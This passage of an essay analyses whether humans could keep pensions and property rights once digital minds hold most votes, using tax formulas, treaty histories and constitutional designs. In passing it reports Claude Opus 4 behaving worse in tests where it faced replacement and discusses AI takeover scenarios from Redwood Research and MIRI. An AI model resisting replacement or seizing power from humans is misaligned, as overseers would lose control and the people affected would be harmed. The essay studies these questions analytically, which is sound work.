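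Suppose payers believe that a general willingness to rob minorities would raise the risk to their own claims by 5 percentage points, while a single exception would not raise it at all. If they think there is an even chance that seizing human claims shows a general willingness, the added risk they expect, q, is 2.5 points, which is enough to protect claims that cost 1 percent of income. If they put that chance at 10 percent, q is 0.5 points, which is too low to protect those claims. The cheaper pension needs a q of only 0.045 points, so it would survive until the chance fell below 0.9 percent.

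Assadi replies with the example of Martin Niemöller, the German pastor who wrote the lines about staying silent when "they" came for other people. Niemöller supported Hitler at first and did not object to discrimination against Jews. He became a dissident when the regime turned on Christians of recent Jewish ancestry, including members of his own congregation. Discrimination spread to a new group, as the precedent argument predicts, but Niemöller did not object until it reached people he knew, so his fear came too late to protect those already targeted.

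Robbing a clearly marked group can also harm people outside it, and the robbery may continue anyway. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) quotes the historian Pieter Emmer on the Portuguese Inquisition, which confiscated the property of merchants it suspected of secretly practising Judaism. Lenders could not recover their money once the Inquisition had jailed a debtor, and foreign merchants became reluctant to trade with any Portuguese. The king and the nobility could do little about it, because the church had its own power and the Inquisition depended on the property it seized for its income.

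Assadi also doubts that the important division would be between humans and AI systems. He expects mixed coalitions, or rival groups of AI systems once humans matter less, and says current AI models do not seem to have an alien culture. He thinks the surest way to create the division is to deny AI systems rights, because slave revolts have often led to indiscriminate massacres of free people. In 1804, for example, Haiti's ruler Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the killing of all the French in the country.

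Hanson and the forum essayist therefore gave similar advice. Hanson wanted uploads to live and work among ordinary people, and to lend and sell to them through the same institutions. He warned against banishing uploads to space or the seas, taxing them especially heavily or treating them as property. The essayist hoped for many kinds of robot and many mixtures of human and machine, all under the same laws, so that nobody could draw a clear line between humans and robots.

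Humans and digital minds can share rules more easily for property than for pensions. The same law of ownership can cover a human's shares and an upload's, but a pension that only humans can draw needs its own rule, which digital minds could repeal without changing any rule that protects them. A scheme that pooled both groups and paid according to need would avoid this problem.

### Useful and useless people

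Filan's line between useful and useless minds would also make the seizure look like an exception, unless the useful minds expected to become obsolete or feared a strike by those that did. He also tested the fear of precedent against the way people treat animals. If the strong spared the weak to set an example for those who might later be stronger still, people who expected superhuman AI would have a reason not to kill pigs. Assadi answered that pigs do not respect a rule against killing either, and that most people have never thought about powerful AI. Filan's impression was that people who work on AI risk are more often vegetarian than the general public, though most still eat meat. Assadi said the argument might lead him to become vegetarian again. The comparison is loose, since nobody knows whether future AI systems would care how humans had treated pigs. Still, the people most familiar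 with the risk have mostly not given up meat because of it.

### Minds that can trust each other

Property rules are useful partly because strangers can't easily trust one another. If digital minds could make unbreakable agreements, they could promise never to rob each other and still rob humans, so q would be zero.

Assadi thinks such agreements would be difficult even for very rational minds. Each side may know things that it cannot prove to the other, and neither can easily bind its future self. AI systems could show each other their code, but neural networks are too opaque for the code to reveal what they will do. They could also build a "treaty bot" together to enforce an agreement, though one side might hide a flaw in it.

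Assadi adds that better coordinators do not usually rob worse ones who live under the same law. Amazon has far better legal and management systems than a man selling ice cream on the beach, yet it does not take his property. Filan thought the gap between humans and AI systems might be more like the one between ants and humans. Assadi cited the researcher Katja Grace's argument that people don't trade with ants mainly because the two cannot communicate, whereas AI systems and humans could. Filan still expected AI systems to develop some form of cooperation that humans could not join, perhaps one that involved simulating a partner in detail before doing business. Assadi replied that many AI systems might be unable to join it either, and would then have the same reason as humans to worry.

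Copying causes a more immediate problem, because the number of independent decisions matters more than the number of minds. The forum essayist pointed out that three agents with half of all power could organize a takeover more easily than millions could. If the 8 trillion payers were copies of 1,000 people, and each set of copies voted together, 501 sets of equal size would make a majority. If they were copies of three AI models in equal numbers, two sets would be enough. If copies of a single model held most of the votes, they would have no reason to fear being outvoted.

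Assadi put the risk of a catastrophe such as human extinction at 5 to 10 percent even if governments gave AI systems property rights, largely because a single AI might overtake everyone else and have no equals to alarm. Assadi thought the risk was perhaps twice as high without those rights.

### Safety through trade

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, also want AI systems to own property and make contracts, but they expect trade to keep the peace. In their model, an AI that attacks humans who are not attacking it gains 5,000 and ends all dealings with them. An ordinary trade earns each side only 3, but they can repeat it. After 1,667 trades, the AI has earned more than it would have gained by attacking.

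The model leaves out interest. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally only mean that more trades were needed. But interest also limits the value of an endless series of trades. At 5 percent a year, the trades would have to happen more than about 80 times a year to be worth more than the attack, however long they continued.

Humans must also have something to sell. They could sell land and other resources, but only until AI systems had bought what they wanted. After that, peace would depend on human labour. Salib and Goldstein illustrate how labour might keep its value with the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She would still pay a slower accountant $300, because doing her taxes herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. An AI short of computer chips might hire humans for the same reason, since humans don't need chips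 to live. But if it was short of energy, which humans do need, it would do better to take the energy and let them starve. Salib and Goldstein accept that private law rights would do little good once humans had no such advantage.

Assadi's argument still covers humans who can no longer earn a wage, because it relies on what digital minds stand to lose to one another, not on what humans can offer. It protects property owners better than people who own nothing, whom trade does not help either.

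### Promises to Native American nations

American governments have made many promises to Native American nations, which most American voters could never join. Assadi discusses the Cherokees, who had treaties with the federal government. Thomas Jefferson hoped they would adopt modern farming, which needed less land, and give up the rest in what Assadi calls a semi-coerced sale. They did take up modern farming, but settlers invaded their land anyway, and Andrew Jackson's administration sent them to Oklahoma. Assadi thinks this was a mistake even from the Americans' point of view, because other tribes stopped trusting American offers and the wars against them became more costly.

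The example supports Assadi's argument less than he suggests. When the government broke the treaties, other tribes learned that it broke treaties with tribes, but white landowners had little reason to fear for their own deeds, so q was close to zero for most of the people who voted. The harm he describes fell largely on soldiers and settlers at the frontier.

Filan worried that one seizure could set off others. If each of 500 kinds of AI had an independent 0.5 percent chance of seizing something, there would be a 92 percent chance that at least one did. After the first seizure, everyone would already expect more, so a second would add less to q and the other AIs would have less reason to hold back. Assadi thought AI systems might police one another, as the United States should have policed the settlers, but Filan pointed out that the United States could hardly have policed its own president.

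The Treaty of Canandaigua is a better test, because the United States has kept one of the treaty's promises and broken another. According to Cayuga Nation's *Canandaigua Treaty of 1794*, the Haudenosaunee, or Six Nations, sent 1,600 representatives to the negotiations. Colonel Timothy Pickering signed for President Washington on 11 November 1794. DocsTeach's *Treaty with Six Nations* explains that the treaty returned more than a million acres that the Seneca, one of the six, had been forced to cede in 1784. The Six Nations also received goods worth $10,000 and yearly payments, and in return let Americans build and safely travel a road through their territory.

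The treaty text, reproduced in the New York State Museum's *Treaty of Canandaigua* (2025), acknowledges the Seneca's land as their property. The United States promised that it would "never claim the same, nor disturb" them, and that the land would remain theirs until they chose to sell it.

SNI News' *Canandaigua Treaty of 1794* (2022) reported that the federal government still provided $4,500 a year for cloth, which the Six Nations distribute among their people. The Oneida, one of the Six Nations, write in *The Treaty of Canandaigua and the Oneida Annuity Payments* (2016) that they receive their annuity every year.

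The land guarantee did not hold. According to a wiki page on Fandom, the government condemned 10,000 acres of the Seneca's Allegany reservation in 1960 for the Kinzua Dam, whose reservoir flooded the land, and 600 Seneca had to move. Governments normally have to pay for land they condemn, but the treaty had promised the Seneca that they could refuse to sell.

The condition G < q × V fits both outcomes. Stopping the cloth payment would save each American about a thousandth of a cent a year, so almost any embarrassment would outweigh the gain. Inflation has also made the promise cheaper to keep. If prices rose by an average of 1.3 percent a year, the $4,500 payment lost about 95 percent of its value between 1794 and 2022. The valley was worth much more to the government, and taking it posed no new threat to other landowners, because the government could already condemn their land.

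Officials may instead keep sending the cloth out of habit, or because the Six Nations value it as a sign that the treaty is alive. SNI News says the treaty has been violated but "has never been broken".

The Seneca lost the valley through eminent domain, which applies to every American landowner. Hanson's advice to put everyone under one law would not have helped them, because their treaty had given them more than that law did. A pension for humans alone would also be a special promise, but at 0.045 percent of a wage it would be closer in cost to the treaty cloth than to the valley. Leaving humans the land that digital minds wanted for data centres would cost more, as leaving the Seneca the valley would have.

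## Goodwill and what it would cost

Digital minds might also support humans simply because they wish them well. How much goodwill this takes depends on the cost, since a payer that would happily give strangers a thousandth of its income might refuse to give them half. If H is the number of humans, M the number of payers, b the yearly benefit each human receives and y the average payer's yearly income, the tax rate t is

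t = (H/M) × (b/y)

With 1,000 payers for each human, the pension of 45 used in earlier examples would cost each payer 0.045 percent of their wage of 100. A pension of ten times a payer's income would cost 1 percent, and one of 1,000 times a payer's income would cost everything the payers earn.

A payer also has to pay for the computer it runs on, and the tax comes out of what is left. The table compares two payers that each earn 100 a year, one that costs 50 a year to run and one that costs 99.

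| Yearly benefit per human | Tax per payer | Share of what is left if running costs are 50 | Share of what is left if running costs are 99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 45 | 0.045 | 0.09% | 4.5% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.2% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 20% | Impossible |
| 50,000 | 50 | 100% | Impossible |

M × y in the formula is the total income of all payers, so copying more of them reduces the share needed to support humans only if that total grows. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* reports that on Hanson's assumptions the em economy would be thousands to perhaps billions of times larger than the human one within two years. A pension fixed at 45 would then take a share thousands of times smaller, while one tied to total income would take the same share.

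### One ten-thousandth for humans

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) compares three ways of dividing the world's resources: everything to humans, everything to digital minds that get far more well-being from each unit of resources than humans can, or 99.99 percent to the digital minds and 0.01 percent to humans. Someone who wanted the greatest total well-being would consider the third option about 99.99 percent as good as the second. Humans might consider it more than 90 percent as good as having everything, because digital minds would create so much wealth. Each side could therefore accept it to avoid the risk of ending up with nothing.

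The 90 percent depends on how quickly people stop caring about extra wealth. Suppose total wealth reached a trillion times today's level. With 0.01 percent of it, humans would be a hundred million times richer than now. That is eight tenfold increases instead of twelve, so if each were worth the same to them, the compromise would be worth two thirds as much as having everything. If they had all they wanted long before that point, the compromise would be worth nearly as much as having everything. In the earlier examples, 0.01 percent of the payers' income would give each human only 10 a year, and the payers' income would have to grow to four and a half times its size for that share to cover a pension of 45.

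The split also has to last once digital minds hold nearly all the votes. A voter that cared only about total well-being would then have a reason to end it, because giving the last 0.01 percent to digital minds would increase the total slightly. Shulman and Bostrom accept that simple utilitarianism implies we should transfer everything and let humanity perish once humans were no longer useful. In their example, the same energy budget could keep one human alive for a month or ten digital minds for a year. A voter equally kind to all would choose the ten minds, so humans need voters who care about them in particular. Shulman and Bostrom note that many people already think it acceptable to protect minorities that are expensive to support, such as the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British royal family.

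### Payers with nothing to spare

Hanson's forecast leaves digital minds with less to give away. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) describes an uploaded contract lawyer who is offered money to let someone make a copy of her. She accepts if she thinks the copy could earn enough to find life worth living. Even a few such lawyers would keep accepting until the wage fell to the lowest that any of them would take, and many other lawyers would lose their jobs. io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* reports that Hanson expects each wage to fall to the cost of the hardware, plus a share of the training costs and whatever extra it takes to get two productive uploads to compete for the job. Split among a billion copies, the training cost would add very little. The resulting wage would be near subsistence for an upload and far below what a human needs to live.

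Even 1 percent of income would be a burden for payers like these. An upload that worked 12 hours a day and earned just enough to cover its running costs would need to work about seven more minutes a day to pay it. If it was already working as long as it could, paying would leave it unable to cover those costs.

Digital minds might also resent the people they were paying, since in Hanson's scenario humans are rich as a group. His 1994 essay recommended taxing uploads and their copies, instead of banning them, to compensate people who lost out. But he conceded in a footnote that, if each copy is counted separately, this would be "a tax on the poor, paid to the relatively rich".

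The payers might not bear the tax for long, though. If investors make new copies whenever a copy can cover its costs, after-tax wages cannot stay below those costs. An employer would have to pay about 101 for a mind that costs 100 to run, and would hire fewer of them. The surviving minds would be no worse off, and much of the cost would fall on the owners of land and hardware, many of whom are human in Hanson's scenario. But the adjustment could be brutal, because the number of minds would fall partly through owners shutting down those that could not pay.

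Humans could not count on wages to close the gap. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* gives a roughly one in three chance that human wages crash below subsistence within 20 years, and roughly two in three within 100. It also forecasts that land and energy will become the main constraints on the economy. Food and housing require both, so b could rise while the running costs of digital minds fell.

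### Why each giver waits for the others

Even payers with money to spare and some affection for humans might not give. Hochman and Rodgers (1969) explain why in *Pareto Optimal Redistribution*. In their example, Mutt has $10,000 a year and Jeff has $3,000. Mutt is happier when Jeff has more, so a transfer can leave both better off. If they were the only two people, Mutt would probably make it voluntarily. In a large population, everyone who cares about the poor benefits when somebody else gives, so each would rather keep their own money. Hochman and Rodgers suggest that this temptation to free-ride is a reason to have a government.

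With 8 trillion payers, affection too weak to produce a single gift could still produce a unanimous vote for a tax that goes to humans. Suppose each payer values a unit of money in any human's hands at a billionth of a unit in its own. Giving away 1 unit would be worth only a billionth of a unit to the payer, so it gives nothing. A tax of 1 unit on every payer would also take 1 unit from it, but humans would receive 8 trillion units, which it values as much as 8,000 of its own.

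This calculation overstates the payers' goodwill, because few people care twice as much when twice as many strangers benefit. A payer might care only about how a typical human is doing. The tax of 1 would give that human 1,000, so the payer would support the tax even if it cared very little about the human, as long as it valued the human's money at more than a thousandth of its own.

Real people do give to charity, however. In *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, Andreoni (1988) found that if donors care only about the total that recipients get, the fraction who give shrinks towards zero as the economy grows. He concluded that people must also have other motives. In *Impure altruism and donations to public goods*, Andreoni (1990) proposed that they also enjoy the act of giving, a feeling he called a warm glow. If a tenth of the payers felt this warm glow, they could fund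 every human pension by giving 0.45 each, less than half a percent of their wages. If only 1 percent did, each would have to give 4.5.

A donor who enjoys giving can choose other causes, and the 45 a year that would support one human could instead support 900 retired uploads running at human speed. Hanson told io9 that charity from ems might focus on offering humans the chance to become ems. That would cost about a thousandth as much as a pension, but people who don't believe their upload would be them wouldn't see it as help.

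A tax may also replace charity rather than add to it. Warr (1982), in *Pareto optimal redistribution and private charity*, showed that donors like those Hochman and Rodgers describe cut their gifts by a dollar for each extra dollar the government transfers. If donors already gave each human 20 a year, a tax that provided 15 would leave humans no better off, and one that provided 45 would raise their income to 45, not 65. If voters later repealed the tax, humans would depend on donors resuming their gifts.

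### Uploads, ancestors and training

Uploads would begin with human feelings. Hanson told io9 that they would be "psychologically human", though he was referring to how they would handle hierarchy and coalition politics. He also expects clans of copies to become the strongest form of organization, and clan members might feel more loyalty to one another than to humans. Besides any affection for their own relatives, uploads might keep the ordinary sympathy people feel for strangers in need.

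But employers would choose which people to copy, and they might not choose the sympathetic ones. Caplan argued on Econlib that they would prefer the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics with little personal life. Such people might be content to pay a tax when told to, but they might equally side with an employer who opposed it.

Gratitude towards ancestors might also motivate AI systems that had never been human. If they treated it as a debt for past work, it would end once they had repaid what humans spent on them. But gratitude has no set amount, and people often honour ancestors long after any debt to them has lapsed. Digital minds could honour humans with a monument, though, which would cost much less than feeding them.

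Developers could also train digital minds to care about humans. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a supermajority of digital minds that live well and want to uphold the arrangement, including when they design their successors. They ask whether it is wrong to engineer a mind to consent. Many people would object to doing this to a child through its genes, but that would override the child's natural starting point, whereas a programmer has to choose some preferences for an AI system. A light preference for respecting humans might also cause the system no inner conflict and leave it free to live its own life.

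Developers train AI models to be considerate to the people who use them, but politeness in conversation is weak evidence of how a model would vote on a tax. The results of training are also hard to judge, as Starlight's doubts about the newer Claude models' calm about being retired showed. A considerate model may also behave worse when it has something to lose, as Claude Opus 4 did in the tests where it faced replacement.

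*But why would the AI kill us?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that horses still exist after losing their economic use because some humans enjoy having them around. The same affection in AI would protect humans, but the post calls instilling it a big problem that nobody knows how to solve.

### Selection against givers

Minds that give less have more to spend on copying themselves. Suppose each mind earns 100 a year, costs 50 to run and spends the rest on copies. One that gives 1 a year to humans has 49 left instead of 50, so its line of copies grows 2 percent more slowly. By the time a line that gives nothing has grown from 1,000 minds to 8 trillion, which takes about 33 doublings, a line of givers that started at the same size would be about 63 percent as large.

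If each mind gave only 0.045, the givers would end up 2 percent behind. But if running costs rose to 99, even that gift would take 4.5 percent of what each mind had left, and the givers' line would be about 36 percent as large as the non-givers'. In his 1994 essay, Hanson expects evolution among uploads to eliminate spending on "frills" that don't add to long-term productivity. Gifts to humans would be an obvious example.

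A tax largely removes this disadvantage, because minds that dislike humans pay as much as those that like them. Countries would still compete with each other. Hanson told io9 that a more competitive em economy would select more strongly against places whose rules put them at a disadvantage. A firm choosing where to run its workers would hardly care about a tax of 0.045 percent, but might care about one of 10 percent.

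Goodwill could also fade if other developers build the later minds. Suppose 90 percent of digital voters care about humans at first, and each new generation has 1 percent fewer caring voters than the last. Voters who care would lose their majority after 59 generations, or about six calendar years if a generation lasts one 37-day career. Designers who cared about humans could prevent the decline by training the same concern into each new generation, as Shulman and Bostrom propose, but they would have to keep most of the market.

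### How little might be enough

Patel thinks any reliance on affection is naive. He ridicules the idea of getting every AI, forever, to love humanity so much that it gives up its whole surplus. He writes that if Peru wanted a deal with China, it would look for terms that rewarded China for keeping the deal and penalized it for breaking it, rather than try to make Xi Jinping and every later Chinese leader fall in love with Peru.

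Patel's objection is strong against a plan that depends on love, but humans may need much less. A pension of 45 would take less than a thousandth of the surplus of a payer that costs 50 to run, and would need the support of only a majority of voters. A participant in an online debate about AI takeover similarly argued that people devote more than a millionth of their resources to what weaker creatures want, so it would be surprising if AI systems were a million times less kind. But the participant conceded that training would eventually remove kindness if it was a serious handicap often enough.

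Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that if AIs seized power, keeping humans alive would delay their industrial expansion by less than a month, and they would probably lose well under a billionth of their long-run resources as a result. It puts the chance that such AIs would have at least a small motive to do this at about 85 percent, and the chance that the motive would be too weak to matter at around 20 percent. The motive could be insufficient if the AIs were impatient, or if many of them were racing each other and could not agree to slow down. These are guesses about AIs that have taken over, and a digital electorate with working courts would probably find it easier to reach such an agreement.

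A digital mind with no goodwill toward humans would not support them just because doing so took little of its income. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little* considers a superintelligence that encloses the Sun to collect its energy. Leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight would take less than half a billionth of its income. The essay compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 out of $170 billion, and points out that he says no. The comparison is a weaker objection to support paid through taxes, since a rich man who ignores a stranger's letter may still pay taxes that support strangers.

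Payers with weak goodwill might also provide very little. Redwood Research notes that AIs that cared only slightly about humans could boil the oceans and keep humans alive in a shelter, or keep them only as uploads for perhaps a trillionth of the AIs' resources. In the tax formula, the payers choose the pension b as well as the tax t. An electorate that cared just enough to prevent starvation could cut the pension from 45 to 5, saving each payer 0.04 a year.

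## Constitutional rules that do not depend on numbers

An electorate that sets the size of the pension can make it very small. Humans might prevent this by putting rules into a constitution before digital minds can vote. Until then, human voters decide whether digital minds get the vote and on what terms, so they can offer it in exchange for the rules. The rules would have to protect humans better than their 0.1 percent of the votes could, and keep doing so after the digital majority needed nothing more from humans.

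### One vote and one payment for every mind

Shulman and Bostrom point out that humans could lose their position even if everyone kept to principles that most people now accept. If every mind has one vote, a digital majority controls both transfers and property law. If every mind also draws the same basic income, the payment falls below what a human needs to live.

A basic income costs its payers little when nearly everyone who draws it also pays for it. With 8 trillion payers and 8 billion humans, a tax of 45.045 on each payer would give 45 to every mind. Each payer would get 45 back, so its net cost would be 0.045, the same as for a pension of 45 paid only to humans.

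The problem is minds that draw the payment without working. A digital mind running at human speed costs 0.05 a year in the earlier examples, so one payment of 45 could keep 900 of them running for a year. If each new mind could claim as well, their number could grow 900-fold every year, from one mind to 656 billion after four years and 590 trillion after five.

Taxpayers would limit the budget long before then. Suppose they fixed it at 8 trillion a year, which is 1 percent of all wages. Creating new claimants would remain profitable until there were 160 trillion recipients, each receiving 0.05 a year. That would be enough for digital minds to live on, but not humans. Giving the money to whoever benefits most would not help humans either, because digital minds cost much less to keep alive.

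### Limits on copying

Shulman and Bostrom imagine that people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Governments would then soon limit births, because otherwise a few enthusiasts could bankrupt any welfare system. Parents might have to post a bond large enough to cover the child's needs, or apply for one of a fixed number of permits. Shulman and Bostrom think similar rules for digital minds would be fair if we would accept them for humans who could reproduce as easily.

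Requiring a bond from anyone who creates a digital mind would stop people from creating minds just to collect the payment. At 5 percent interest, a bond of 1 would keep a digital mind running at human speed for ever. But a digital majority could apply the same rule to human parents. A human child needs 45 a year, which would require a bond of 900. Although the law would treat everyone alike, humans without property could not have children.

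Copying also affects elections. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023), a very tentative list of ideas, argues that once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a democracy must either regulate their creation or modify the rule of one person, one vote. Bostrom and Shulman's earlier paper suggested that people who copy themselves might have to share their vote with the copies, so that nobody could win an election by buying more computers.

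The table compares this with other rules, supposing that all 8 trillion digital minds are copies of 1,000 people.

| Voting rule | Human share of the votes | Human share if the number of digital minds doubles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One vote for each mind | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Each human vote counts 500 times | 33% | 20% |
| A third of the votes reserved for humans | 33% | 33% |
| All copies of a person share one vote | Over 99.9999% | Over 99.9999% |

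The last rule would do far more than protect a minority, because it would leave 8 trillion workers with 1,000 votes between them and humans would set the taxes as they do now. Nearly everyone who paid those taxes would have a reason to overturn the rule. It also doesn't fit AI systems that were never human, because the company that trains a model has no vote to share. Lawmakers would have to decide how many votes each model deserved, with no natural way to choose the number.

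Bostrom and Shulman also suggest that illegally made copies should have less political power than similar minds, so that nobody gains by making them. To enforce this, the authorities would need to know what happens inside private computers. They could send a digital inspector that reports any crime and then erases its memory of everything else it saw.

### Reserved votes and fixed shares

A little over a third of the votes would let humans block any constitutional amendment that needed a two-thirds majority. But reserved votes count on every subject, including those that hardly concern humans, such as laws on who may pause a digital mind. The majority would lose out whenever humans outvoted part of it on these other subjects. Reserving votes for humans would also be hard to justify. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether favouring humans over digital minds of equal moral status would resemble a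 doctrine of racial supremacy. States favour their own citizens over poorer foreigners, but if the reason is that citizens share a community, it would also apply to the digital administrators and assistants whom humans dealt with every day.

A fixed share of output leaves other laws alone. Bostrom and Shulman list three minimum shares for humans, and think the case for each is weaker than for the one before:

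- Everybody should have access to at least a fantastically good life.
- Everybody should have at least a quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe.
- Existing humanity should control a significant fraction, such as 10 percent, of all accessible resources and wealth.

Ten percent of the payers' wages would give each human 10,000 a year, which is 222 times the pension of 45. If each human instead received a quadrillionth of those wages, that would be 0.8 a year, and the economy would have to grow 56-fold before it reached 45.

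A fixed share grows with the economy without any further vote, but its value depends on what it is a share of and how recently that was measured. If it were a share of wages, employers could reduce it by paying digital minds partly in free computing time. If the economy doubled every month, as Hanson thinks possible, a share of last year's output would be worth about 1/4,100 of the same share of this year's. That might still buy food, but not land whose price had kept up with the economy.

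### A veto over cuts

Humans could instead ask for the right to refuse any cut to their pensions. *Fiscal Constitutions* (Azariadis and Galasso, 2002) models the effect of such a right. People in the model work for one period, are retired for the next, and care only about themselves. The young outnumber the old, and pensions give a better return than saving.

Under simple majority rule, as in Boldrin and Rustichini's game, workers' fear of losing their own pensions can sustain almost any pattern of taxes, including taxes that rise and fall chaotically.

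Under the alternative constitution, the young propose a tax, and the old choose between this proposal and the previous period's tax. The old always choose the higher one, so the tax never falls. If there is no pension at the start, the first young generation can propose the tax that would make lifetimes as good as possible if it never changed, which economists call the golden rule. It can do this safely because it can veto any cut once it is old. Any constant pension must then be the golden-rule pension, and any other lasting pattern of taxes moves towards it.

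Only part of this result holds with digital payers and human recipients. If the majority proposed cutting the pension from 45 to 10, humans would choose 45. This depends only on recipients preferring more to less, so it holds even if the payers will never be old humans. But the young in the model propose a pension, or a larger one, because they will draw it themselves. Digital minds would never draw it, so they would not propose one, and a pension that started at zero would stay at zero.

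Azariadis and Galasso also let voters choose between simple majority rule and the veto. Voters can gain from the veto because it commits later generations to paying them. Digital voters would gain nothing by committing anyone to pay humans, so they would prefer majority rule. Humans would therefore need to secure the veto, and a pension they could live on, before digital minds got the vote. They would also need the model's rule that the majority cannot abolish the veto without the recipients' consent.

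The outcome when nobody agrees is just as important. Azariadis and Galasso note that a veto would be "an empty threat" if using it meant no pension at all, because the old would accept any offer above zero. Humans would be in this position if the law that funded their pensions expired every year unless renewed. They would need a permanent law that stayed in force until both sides agreed to change it.

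The law must also specify whether the tax or the pension is fixed. In the model, the tax on each young person is fixed, so the human pension would grow with the number of digital payers. If the veto covered only the amount of the pension, the payers would keep the gain from their growing numbers.

Humans could choose to sell their veto, however well it is written. Suppose the majority offered every living human 600 to give up the pension for good. At 5 percent interest, a pension of 45 a year is worth about 561 to someone with 20 years to live and 882 to someone with 80. Older humans would gain by accepting, newborns would lose, and later generations would get nothing. Requiring two thirds of human voters to agree would make a sale harder, as would protecting voters from manipulation. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that humans might deal with highly persuasive AI systems only through special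 interfaces or with the help of guardian AIs.

### Who makes the majority obey

Azariadis and Galasso take the constitution as given and do not explain why the young, who hold the majority, obey it. Suppose humans vetoed a pension cut and the digital legislature made it anyway. With 0.1 percent of the votes and, most likely, no army, humans would need someone else to enforce the veto.

Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, argues that a democracy is stable only if officials find it in their own interest to respect the limits on their power. He treats the defence of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. People who resist an unlawful government alone will probably fail, so each waits to see whether others will join.

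Suppose the digital population has two equal groups, and a government that breaks the human clause can survive with the support of either one. If one group resists alone, each of its members loses 1. If both resist, the government gives way, and every member loses 0.1 but keeps a constitutional order worth 0.5 to it. Each group will resist if it expects the other to, and stay quiet otherwise. Either outcome can last, and nothing humans do changes the payoffs.

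The government could also pay one group of payers not to resist. If it ended the pension and gave all the savings to half of the payers, each of them would get 0.09 a year, less than the 0.4 that each gains by resisting successfully. Here too, a cheaper pension is safer, because ending it would free less money for such payments.

The wording of the clause partly determines whether the groups expect each other to resist. Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast (2015), in *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution*, argue that a lasting constitution lowers the stakes of politics and gives citizens focal points, which are clear signals for when to act together. A clause that fixed the pension at 0.045 percent of wages would give such a signal, but with a promise of "adequate support" each group could wonder whether the other thought a cut had gone too far.

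Administrators may do more than citizens to hold rulers to a constitution. According to *The Administrative Foundations of Self-Enforcing Constitutions*, constitutional rules often have no effect on whether officials obey the law, and history suggests that rulers are restrained by the administrators who must carry out their policies. If so, humans would depend on the digital officials who send the payments. Pensions would be harder to stop if they were run by an office that collected the money directly from employers and answered to human trustees, rather than paid from the treasury's budget. The government would then have to replace the office's staff or get them to cooperate.

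Most constitutions have not lasted a human lifetime. Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012), in *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions*, estimate a half-life of 16 years for democratic constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005. At that rate, a constitution would have about a 3 percent chance of lasting 80 years. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* similarly estimates that more than half of national constitutions will not last 20 years. A digital mind running at a thousand times human speed would experience 16 years in less than six days, so Caplan's worry about recurring risks applies here too. Pensions can survive the end of a constitution, as German public pensions have done several times since 1889, but the workers who paid for those pensions expected to draw them.

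### Tying the human clause to digital ones

Digital minds would want constitutional protection too. Bostrom and Shulman warn that someone could secretly create, imprison, copy, alter or delete a mind inside a private computer, and that stealing software could amount to kidnapping. Humans could ask for a single article guaranteeing both their pensions and the safety of digital minds, so that the majority could not repeal one guarantee without the other.

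A payer that keeps 50 a year after its running costs would save 0.045 by ending the pension. If repeal raised its yearly risk of deletion by even 1 in 1,100, its expected loss would exceed that saving, even counting only one year's surplus. This argument relies on the same fear as the precedent argument, but here the danger comes from the amendment rule, so it doesn't matter whether digital minds see humans as a special case.

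A majority could get round this by repealing the article and, on the same day, passing a new one that leaves out humans. The constitution could prevent this by requiring a calendar month between repeal and replacement, which minds running at a thousand times human speed would experience as about 82 years without protection. But the majority could first vote to shorten the month, or its courts could rule that the old protections continued in the meantime. Clauses that lawmakers have merely put in the same article are open to this kind of evasion.

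A clause that used the same words for humans and digital minds would be harder to split into separate rules for each group, as with a pooled pension scheme, at least if many voters expected to retire. It might say that nobody who can no longer earn a living shall have an income below the cost of running at human speed.

### New territory

For several decades before the Civil War, free and slave states had equal numbers in the U.S. Senate, which gave the slave states a minority veto over laws against slavery. According to *American Civil War Project*, this "balance rule" also discouraged most Northerners from attacking slavery, by making such attacks burdensome and pointless.

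Congress had to extend the balance as the country grew, and it did so in the compromises of 1820 and 1850. Attempts at another compromise failed in 1861, and *American Civil War Project* identifies the failure to extend the rule as the immediate cause of the breakdown. The case also shows that a veto protects whatever the minority wants to keep, which here was slavery.

A human veto could fail in the same way, without anyone repealing it. Bostrom and Shulman note that the overwhelming majority of resources, even within the Solar System, lie in outer space, so existing territorial arrangements offer no stable framework. If most digital minds moved to a new jurisdiction where humans had no veto, the old veto would apply to a shrinking tax base. Humans would need the veto to cover new settlements from the start.

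### Cyprus and Åland

Cyprus became independent in 1960 under a constitution that strongly protected its minority. Turkish Cypriots were about 18 percent of the population but held 15 of the 50 seats in the House of Representatives. Under Article 78, a law imposing taxes needed separate majorities among the Greek Cypriot and the Turkish Cypriot members. If all 15 Turkish Cypriot members voted, eight of them could stop a tax that the other 42 members wanted.

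The Turkish Cypriot members used this power in 1961, when the tax laws left over from British rule needed renewal. They refused to renew them, partly to press for the 30 percent of public-service jobs that the constitution had promised their community, and the laws lapsed. Unlike in the model of Azariadis and Galasso, failing to agree meant having no tax law, so the minority's refusal threatened the whole state's finances.

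On 30 November 1963 President Makarios, a Greek Cypriot, proposed thirteen amendments that would have abolished the separate majorities. Fighting broke out three weeks later. Turkish Cypriots stopped taking part in the government, and the two sides still dispute whether they left or Greek Cypriots drove them out. The remaining members made laws without them, and in 1964 the Supreme Court of Cyprus accepted this on the ground of necessity.

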